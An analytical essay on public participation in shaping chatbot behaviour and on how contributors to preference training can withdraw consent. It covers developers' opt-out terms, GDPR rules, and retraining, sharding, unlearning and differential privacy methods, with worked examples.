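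Open answers can also include reasons and exceptions. One participant who disliked guardrails described a chatbot that had refused to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. In a comparison, this person's vote against a refusal would look the same as one from someone who wanted help with a crime. Another participant, answering a survey question that encouraged people to think about different contexts, wrote that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A single comparison cannot record both a default and its exception.

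Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that current methods must be failing to identify what people want, because models still make up facts despite public demand for accuracy. This does not follow, since a company may know that users want accuracy and still be unable to provide it.

### Consultation and the power to decide

OpenAI's survey was a consultation, meaning that the company listened to people's views and could choose whether to act on them. People have power over a decision only if the result stands even when the company dislikes it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company may propose changes and that a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of revisions.

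Anthropic's participants had more control over the result, because their votes largely determined which principles went into the experimental model. But the company was free to ignore the result in its products and mostly did. Coyne's two conditions for giving raters authority are that the sample is random or representative and that the developer agrees to follow the raters' decisions. Anthropic partly met the first condition, and neither company met the second.

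The organizers also had power over the questions. Participants on Polis could raise subjects the researchers had not thought of, though the researchers could remove those subjects. OpenAI's participants could write their own criteria, but only for prompts the company had chosen. Neither exercise let participants vote on whether to release a model or how its developer should make money from it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not affect such decisions and say they do not claim to represent the will of the American public.

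In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues also question what the word "constitution" implies when a company applies it to its own document. They recommend that Anthropic cite human rights law, including the United Nations' guiding principles for business. This would give outsiders a standard that the company did not write, although judges and governments disagree about how to apply such law.

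### Whether a thousand people can speak for the world

A thousand people can be enough to estimate opinion in a large population. With a random sample of n people, the margin of error for an evenly divided question is about

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

The margin of error for a sample of 1,000 people is about 3 percentage points, and it is almost the same whether the population is a million or a billion. The formula assumes that everyone had the same chance of being selected, so it does not include the error from leaving out people who cannot read English.

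The sample also becomes small when divided by country or prompt. About two thirds of OpenAI's participants lived in 18 countries outside the United States, an average of about 37 per country. Even if they had been chosen at random, the margin of error for each country would be about 16 points. In CoVal, an average of only about 17 people supplied the criteria for each prompt, which would give a margin of 24 points. OpenAI could look for patterns across many prompts, but its survey could not establish what people in Kenya, or in the world as a whole, think about a particular answer.

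In larger studies, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, and the values survey behind Agarwal and colleagues' dataset covers 92 countries. These studies describe national differences better, but surveying more people does not give the public more power. A world average also raises the question of whether an American should have a say in how a chatbot answers a Kenyan about Kenyan customs. For many subjects, separate samples and separate defaults would be fairer than one global vote, and OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults.

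### When public preferences conflict with safety

OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political messages illustrates the case for overruling the public. A participant who sees one tailored message may reasonably find it harmless. The danger comes from producing millions of them, each fitted to a voter's weaknesses, and someone ranking four answers cannot see that danger. A company can also observe misuse that the public never hears about. Finally, the people a decision harms may not have taken part, as with children in a survey of adults.

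Majorities can also treat minorities badly. Before its 2025 survey, OpenAI funded teams to test democratic methods. OpenAI reported that one team always found a small group who thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and that majority voting produced rules this group strongly opposed. Several teams therefore looked for proposals with support across divided groups, much as Polis does. This helps when a compromise exists, but otherwise somebody still has to decide whether the minority has a right to what it wants or is asking for something dangerous.

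Public opinion may also be unstable. VentureBeat reported that many of the funded teams found views could change from one day to the next. This is a reason to give people evidence and time to discuss it before they decide, as citizens' assemblies do. Neither Anthropic's exercise nor OpenAI's survey included such discussion, and both research teams suggest adding discussion or more time for reflection.

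The argument for company judgement is weaker when the company has an interest in the answer. Experts can establish that targeted propaganda is effective, but their expertise doesn't settle how much political freedom people should give up to prevent it. A company may also describe a risk to its reputation as a risk to the public, or decide that a popular request is safe because granting it would be profitable. OpenAI gave reasons for the proposals it turned down, so outsiders can dispute its reasoning. It could go further by stating in advance which safety limits are not open to a vote, letting a representative panel make binding decisions on the rest, and having someone outside the company check any veto.

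## Consent and its withdrawal: terms, law and tests of removal

People who help train a chatbot may later want to withdraw their contribution. A freelance rater may come to object to the product, or a user may discover that a conversation about their divorce has become training data. Their options depend on the terms under which they contributed, the law where they live, and how many models have already been trained on the data.

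### What raters and users agree to

Paid raters' contracts usually assign their work to the labour vendor or the developer, so a rater who changes their mind can stop working but normally can't reclaim comparisons already delivered. Coyne's account of the rater's role gives this arrangement some support. A contractor who applied a company's guidelines was expressing the company's view, and has a weaker claim to withdraw it than a PRISM participant has to withdraw a personal view on abortion.

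Raters keep their rights under data-protection law after they sell their work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments as personal data about the candidate and recognised that they were also information about the examiner. Comparing two answers is similar to commenting on an exam script, so a comparison is probably personal data as long as somebody can link it to the rater.

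Users supply prompts, whole conversations and occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings under a product's terms and settings, usually without pay and often without thinking of themselves as contributors. One training record can combine a user's prompt with a contractor's judgement. If the user withdraws the conversation, the developer has to remove the judgement too, but if only the contractor withdraws, the developer can keep the conversation and ask someone else to judge it.

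### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The report drew on leaked documents and real prompts. Some of the conversations contained sensitive personal details. The documents showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Contractors, with at least some direction from OpenAI, therefore decided what counted as a good reply, rather than the people who wrote the prompts.

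The contractors could not see usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first, but warns in its documentation that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

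Removing these details protects users but leaves reviewers with less context for judging whether an answer suits the person who asked. Developers could reduce this conflict by asking users to describe their situation for the reviewer, which would at least let users choose what to reveal.

A person who worked with the prompts told Cox they did not think users knew about the reviewers. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared. By December 2026, OpenAI stated in its help pages that authorised staff and service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It also stated that it may send selected content to outside companies for "data annotation", a phrase that many users may not realise can mean a stranger reading their chats.

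Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. It said this applied to users who had switched the setting on, and that it removed account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Contractors at other companies may see more personal information. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them access some for personalisation projects.

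### What opting out covers

Sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Business, enterprise and education accounts are excluded by default. Customers who pay for a managed workspace therefore start with more protection than individuals, even those who pay.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's users start with sharing on or off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) said users would have a choice, and that existing users would have to make it after 8 October 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude. But Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that Anthropic had turned sharing on by default. Both would be accurate if the switch was already on when the choice appeared, so that users who clicked through without changing it agreed to share.

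The table compares these terms with those in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as of late 2026. It covers personal accounts.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When chats can train models | Unless the user opts out | If the setting is on | If "Keep activity" is on |
| How long the company keeps them | Until the user deletes them | Up to 5 years in training systems, without account details | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed |
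| Effect of switching the setting off | New conversations no longer used | New and stored chats left out of future training | Future chats no longer used |
| Effect of deleting a chat | Removed within 30 days, unless already separated from the account | Not used to train future models | Reviewed copies remain for up to 3 years |
| Effect of giving feedback | The whole conversation may be used, even after opting out | The whole conversation is kept for up to 5 years and may be used | The last 24 hours of chats may be used, even with the setting off |

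Anthropic's switch applies furthest back in time, because it also covers chats the company has already stored. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that "new conversations" will not be used. Users who want to withdraw older conversations have to delete them, and that may be too late for any that OpenAI has already separated from their accounts.

None of these switches removes a user's data from a model already trained on it. Anthropic is the most explicit about this, warning in *How long do you store my data?* that the data will remain in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

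The exception for feedback matters most for preference training, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a preference. A ChatGPT user who has opted out and then marks a reply as bad may hand over the entire conversation. OpenAI and Google can argue that the user chose to send feedback and that a rating is meaningless without the text it rates. But someone who presses thumbs-down is usually complaining about one answer, and may not mean to reverse an earlier decision about their data. A notice beside the button, with an option to send only the rating, would let users complain about an answer without sharing the conversation.

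Other exceptions concern safety. Anthropic says in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that it may still use conversations flagged by its safety systems to improve its internal safety models. OpenAI may train on sessions in one of its cybersecurity programmes even when the ordinary training setting is off. There is a reasonable case for both exceptions, since people trying to misuse a model would otherwise opt out of the training meant to stop them.

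Companies often protect users by cutting the link between a conversation and an account, but this can make withdrawal harder. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and says this is why deleting one's activity does not delete the reviewed copies. Article 11 of the GDPR largely excuses a company from erasure requests if it can show it cannot identify the person, unless the person supplies information that lets the company identify them. A company could avoid this conflict by giving users a random code for each contribution. Users could later present the code to have the record deleted, and the company would not have to store their names with it.

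### Withdrawing consent and objecting

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent only if the company relied on consent to use their data, though in everyday speech telling a company to stop using your data counts as withdrawing consent. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires this to be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

OpenAI and Google rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, as the legal basis for training on ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, cites the company's interest in improving its models for everyone. Google asks for consent before using audio and live recordings to improve its services, but not before using text chats. So a Gemini user withdraws consent for the use of a voice recording but objects to the use of a typed message, even if the words are the same.

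| | Consent | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|
| What the company needs beforehand | The person's agreement | A lawful purpose that needs the data and is not outweighed by the person's rights |
| How the person stops it | Withdraws, without giving a reason | Objects, on grounds relating to their own situation |
| When the company may refuse | When it has another legal basis | When it has compelling grounds that override the person's, or needs the data for legal claims |
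| Whether it must erase the data | Yes, unless it has another legal basis or an exception applies | Yes, if the objection succeeds and no exception applies |

Users do not have to give a reason to opt out with the companies' switches, unlike when they object under Article 21. But an objection can also apply to data the company already holds, so it can cover more than a switch that applies only to future chats.

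The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, accepted in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that developing a chatbot to assist users can be a legitimate interest. The company must then show that it needs the personal data and has no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose. For preference training, a critic could point out that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts in 2022, so a developer can collect comparisons without reading customers' chats. The developer could reply that paid raters do not ask what real users ask. That is true, and it is a reason to use some real conversations, but not necessarily all of them.

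The last step weighs the company's interest against the user's, including what the user could reasonably expect. Project Lily is a problem for OpenAI at this step if users did not imagine that anyone was reading their chats, as the person who spoke to Cox believed. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, and doesn't depend on whether the recipient could identify them. Constantin concludes that hiding usernames from contractors therefore does not settle whether OpenAI told users enough. The case was not about OpenAI, and a regulator would still have to decide whether OpenAI's help pages and privacy policy were adequate.

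Companies can improve their legal position by taking extra steps to protect people. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EDPB's examples include replacing names with codes and offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when developing AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object, so users would not have to justify themselves. But an objection made after training would still come too late to change the model unless the company also had to retrain it.

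Italy's privacy regulator had earlier fined OpenAI €15 million, of which €9 million was for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision should be treated as one regulator's reading of the law rather than as settled. The regulator did not decide what a company must do to a trained model when one contributor withdraws consent.

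### When the law reaches the model

Whether the legal duty to erase a record from a dataset extends to a model trained on it depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could use means reasonably likely to be used to extract personal data about people in its training set, or to obtain such data through ordinary questions. National regulators decide case by case whether a model meets this test, based on the developer's documentation.

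This test is about disclosure, so it protects what a user says in a conversation better than it protects the user's preferences. Suppose a user writes about a medical condition and then chooses the gentler of two replies. The model fails the test if it can later repeat the medical details. If it has only become very slightly gentler with everyone, nobody can extract anything about the user from it, although the user's choice still affects its answers. The GDPR may therefore require the company to delete every record of a person's preference but let the preference remain in the model.

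The opinion also covers models that a company developed unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company keeps using it, regulators must judge whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. If another company uses the model, regulators should ask whether that company appropriately checked how the model was developed. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the original breach should not affect whether later use is lawful.

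This last rule does not protect a company from punishment, though critics could say it rewards breaking the law quickly and fixing the problem afterwards. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* notes that regulators can still impose fines and order the deletion of a training dataset or even the model. Deleting a model is a drastic remedy for one person's complaint, and seems more likely where a company has collected a great deal of data unlawfully.

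### Following one rating through training

Suppose three people compare answers A and B, two choose A, and one of those two later withdraws. A reward model fitted to all three votes alone scores A above B by ln(2/1), or 0.69. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, training makes A 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as B. Deleting the withdrawn vote before training leaves one vote for each answer, so the score gap is zero and the trained model should give each answer half the time.

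| Stage | Effect of deleting the stored rating | What would remove the rating's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dataset | The rating cannot enter later training from this copy | Deleting every other copy as well |
| Reward model | None on scores already learned | Refitting it without the rating |
| Language model | None on its answers | Repeating the preference training from a version that had not learned from the rating |
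| Later models trained on its output | None | Replacing that output and training them again |

A rater's data is easiest to remove from the stored dataset, provided that the developer can find the record. Removal is harder if the dataset is public, because anyone may have downloaded a copy. Anthropic could delete an entry from its 2022 file, but this would not affect the copies on other people's computers. The file also does not identify raters, so a rater who wanted to withdraw their entries would have to recognise them.

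A developer that deletes a rating still has a reward model trained on it. Refitting the reward model without that rating is not enough to remove the rating's influence, because the language model has already been trained on the old scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model.

The model from which retraining starts matters as much as the data. In the example, suppose the developer refits the reward model, finds a gap of zero, and continues training the existing language model. The formula multiplies the starting odds by exp(0/β), which is 1, so the odds stay at 1,024 to one, where the withdrawn vote had put them. To remove the vote's influence, the developer has to go back to a version saved before the vote entered training. Promises to leave data out of "future" models have the same weakness, because if each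 new model starts from the last one, an old rating can continue to influence models that never used it.

A person's preferences can also influence later models through generated text. OpenAI states that it uses its models to generate synthetic prompts and other training materials. If a model trained to favor A wrote example answers for its successor, those answers would tend to resemble A, and nothing in them would identify the person who had voted for A. Small developers that train on scores from GPT-4 would not know that anyone had withdrawn consent.

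### How much one rating changes

One rater's withdrawal has little effect among the 100 raters who split 70–30, though it had a much larger effect in the group of three. The figures again assume equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1.

| Who withdraws | Remaining votes | Score gap | Odds of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70–30 | 0.847 | About 4,800 to 1 |
| One person who chose A | 69–30 | 0.833 | About 4,100 to 1 |
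| One person who chose B | 70–29 | 0.881 | About 6,700 to 1 |

In every case, the model gives answer A more than 99.97% of the time, so a user would never notice the withdrawal. But the score moves more than twice as far when someone in the minority withdraws as when someone in the majority does, because fewer people are left to express the same view.

A developer can estimate such effects without retraining by using influence functions, a statistical tool that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to modern machine learning in 2017. The estimated change in a model's parameters, θ, from removing one example is

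θ_without − θ_with ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · g

Here n is the number of examples. The gradient, g, measures how quickly the loss on the withdrawn example changes as the parameters change, and H measures how sharply the average loss over all the examples curves. In the 70–30 case, the only parameter is the score gap. H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and g is −0.3 for someone who chose A. The estimated change in the gap is −0.3/(100 × 0.21), or −0.0143, and the true change is −0.0144.

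The estimate is less accurate when one person has more influence. For the three raters, the same formula predicts that the score gap falls by 0.50, but it actually falls by 0.69. The estimate also covers only the stage to which the developer applies it. A weak KL penalty can magnify a small error in a reward score into a large error in the odds.

In a large language model, H would be a table with billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Taywon Min and others did this for reward models and used the results to detect biased labels, such as those that favoured an answer for being long. This is evidence that developers can find influential ratings, which is easier than predicting how a finished chatbot would behave without them.

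An average can also hide how unequally people contribute. About 20 workers produced most of Anthropic's early data, each supplying roughly 4% of it on average. If one of them had withdrawn, the company would have lost far more than one rating in 100,000, and perhaps most of its data on the subjects that person liked to discuss. A fair estimate of the effect of withdrawal therefore requires removing all of a person's ratings together.

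### Retraining and sharding

Full retraining is the most reliable way to remove a contribution, because the resulting model never learned from the withdrawn data. The developer deletes the data, returns to a version of the model not yet trained on it, and repeats every later stage. The new model will also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the withdrawn data, because training involves random choices and even two runs on the same data differ slightly.

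Removing ratings usually takes less retraining than removing text from the web. Ratings tend to enter late, so the developer can keep the expensive first stage, in which the model learned to predict text. But the developer must still repeat the preference training and the safety tests, and must have kept the earlier version of the model and a complete record of the data. Doing this for each withdrawal would be impractical for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Handling withdrawals in batches, whenever the company trains a new model anyway, would cost much less. Anthropic's policy of leaving withdrawn chats out of future training is similar, but older models remain in use in the meantime, and removal is complete only if the new model inherits nothing from the old ones.

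Sharding reduces the amount of retraining. In a method called SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and others introduced in 2019, the developer divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, then combines the models' predictions. If each person's data is in only one shard, a withdrawal affects only one of the models. With S shards and k people withdrawing at random, the expected share of models to retrain is

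1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With 20 shards, one withdrawal means retraining 5% of the models. Ten withdrawals handled together mean retraining about 40%, and 50 mean about 92%. The method therefore saves the most retraining when withdrawals are rare or when the developer must handle each one quickly. Handling them in a large batch loses most of the benefit.

A developer could train 20 reward models on separate groups of raters and train the language model on their average score. If a rater withdrew, the developer could quickly replace that group's reward model but would still need to retrain the language model. The developer could avoid this by not training the language model on the scores and using the reward models only to choose among several candidate answers to each user's question. A withdrawal would then take effect as soon as the developer replaced the group's reward model. However, each answer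 would take more computation, and the choice would be limited to what the language model already tended to write.

With Freedman's proposed jury of personal reward models, a developer could also remove a person by deleting their weights, though the basic reward functions would still reflect the people whose comparisons shaped them. Likewise, in systems that give each user a personal embedding, deleting it removes the user's profile but not what the shared parts of the model learned from their choices.

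Sharding may also weaken minority views. A group that supplied 100 comparisons would have an average of five in each of 20 shards. Averaging the models can recover some of the lost accuracy, but a reward model trained on five examples of a concern may not learn to recognise it at all. Putting all the group's comparisons in one shard avoids this, but confines the group's influence to one reward model in 20.

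### Unlearning after training

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. One simple method reverses the usual training step, which makes the model worse at predicting the withdrawn data. This makes some sense for a memorised phone number, because the developer wants the model to stop producing it. With preferences, it can easily go too far, because withdrawing a vote for A is not the same as voting for B. In the 70–30 example with β at 1, removing one vote for A should lower the model's probability of giving A from 70% to 69.7%. A developer who continues until the model no longer favours A overrides the other 69 people who chose it.

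Developers usually balance the reversed step with ordinary training on the data they want to keep. They can also use the influence formula to calculate a small correction. Either result should be tested against a model retrained without the withdrawn ratings. The two models should choose each answer about equally often, including on questions the withdrawn ratings didn't cover. This test requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid, so in practice a developer would run it on small models or occasional samples and hope the results carried over.

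In 2024, Pratyush Maini and others created TOFU, a test in which a language model first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Because the authors do not exist, the researchers could train a comparison model that had never encountered the forgotten ones. None of the standard methods they tried made the model forget effectively. TOFU tests whether a model has forgotten facts, which is easier to check than whether it has forgotten preferences. A researcher can ask a model where an invented author was born, but no single question reveals whether one person's taste for short answers still slightly affects the model.

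The evidence on removing preferences is mostly indirect. Min and colleagues tested methods for finding influential ratings, and TOFU tested whether models can forget facts. Neither study measured whether one person's withdrawn ratings had stopped affecting a chatbot that had completed preference training. Until developers publish such tests, a claim that a model has "unlearned" somebody's preferences deserves much less trust than a promise to retrain the model without them.

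### Limiting influence in advance

Developers can also limit each person's influence before training starts. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, compares training on a dataset, D, with training on D′, the same dataset with one person's data removed. For every possible set of results, S, it requires that

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

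The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε limits how much one person can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, one person can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. An ε of 8 is therefore a very weak formal guarantee, although the actual effect is often smaller.

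The usual way to meet this condition in training is to cap how far each example can move the model and add random noise to every step. A developer can instead protect the ratings before storing them, by flipping each choice with a known probability:

probability of a flip = 1/(1 + e^ε)

With ε at 1, about 27% of choices are flipped, so the 70–30 split looks like 59–41 on average. The developer knows the flip rate and can correct for it, but for a random sample of 100 people, the margin of error around the 70% grows from about 9 percentage points to about 21. Because this method hides people's choices but not the conversations in which they made them, it would not have helped ChatGPT users whose chats contractors were reading.

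A developer also has to decide whether the limit applies to each comparison or each person. For withdrawal, the limit for each person is the relevant one. Half the raters in Community Alignment held 26 or more conversations. If a developer protected each conversation at an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for a person with 26 conversations would weaken to an ε of 2.6, and the factor would rise from 1.1 to about 13.

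Fan Wu and others tested differential privacy in preference training in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They reported performance competitive with ordinary training on tasks that included writing summaries people would prefer. Summaries are a favourable case because many people want similar things from them. On subjects that divide people, the noise added for privacy would most obscure the views that few raters hold, because a method that hides one person's influence also tends to hide the influence of five people who agree.

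Differential privacy guarantees in advance that a model would probably have turned out much the same without any one person's record. This makes later removal less urgent and could help a developer show a regulator that its model is anonymous. It does not carry out a withdrawal, because the developer still holds the record and has still used it, so it would not satisfy somebody who objects to having contributed at all.

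### Whether a tiny influence matters

Developers have a practical argument against removing individual ratings from trained models. In a dataset of hundreds of thousands of comparisons, one person's share is usually too small to detect, while retraining is expensive and other users bear part of the cost. Voters similarly can't take back their ballots after the count, and most people accept this because a result that anyone could reopen would be of little use to everyone else.

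The comparison with elections only partly favours companies, because voters know that they are voting and what the vote will decide. A ChatGPT user who never found the setting did not know that their conversations could train a model or what they would affect. A company may also reuse a conversation in successive models for years, whereas a ballot counts in only one election. Paid raters are closer to voters because they know that their choices will train a model, though they may not know which one or what it will be used for.

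A company that may ignore each withdrawal because it is small may also ignore 100,000 of them, although together they could change the model. Withdrawals are also unlikely to be random. Suppose 15 of the 30 people who chose B withdraw because their group has more reason to worry about surveillance, but only seven of the 70 who chose A do. The remaining votes split 63–15, and support for A rises from 70% to 81%. Honouring every request in full would then make the model less representative of the people who use it.

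Losing ratings when people withdraw is a reason to replace those ratings, but a poor reason to keep them against people's wishes. A developer that knows which groups have withdrawn can recruit willing raters from those groups or give more weight to those who remain, as pollsters do when some people refuse to answer. Either approach requires some record of who the raters are, perhaps as totals for each group without names.

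Leaving a withdrawn rating out of the next training run takes almost no effort, so a company that considers one rating negligible has no good reason to insist on using it again. Anthropic already promises to exclude stored chats in this way, and OpenAI and Google could do the same. Rebuilding an existing model takes more work, so the decision can reasonably depend on the size of the contribution. Removing a single thumbs-up could wait for the next model, but a crowdworker who supplied 4% of the data, a group that withdraws together, or a private conversation that the model can repeat would each justify acting sooner.
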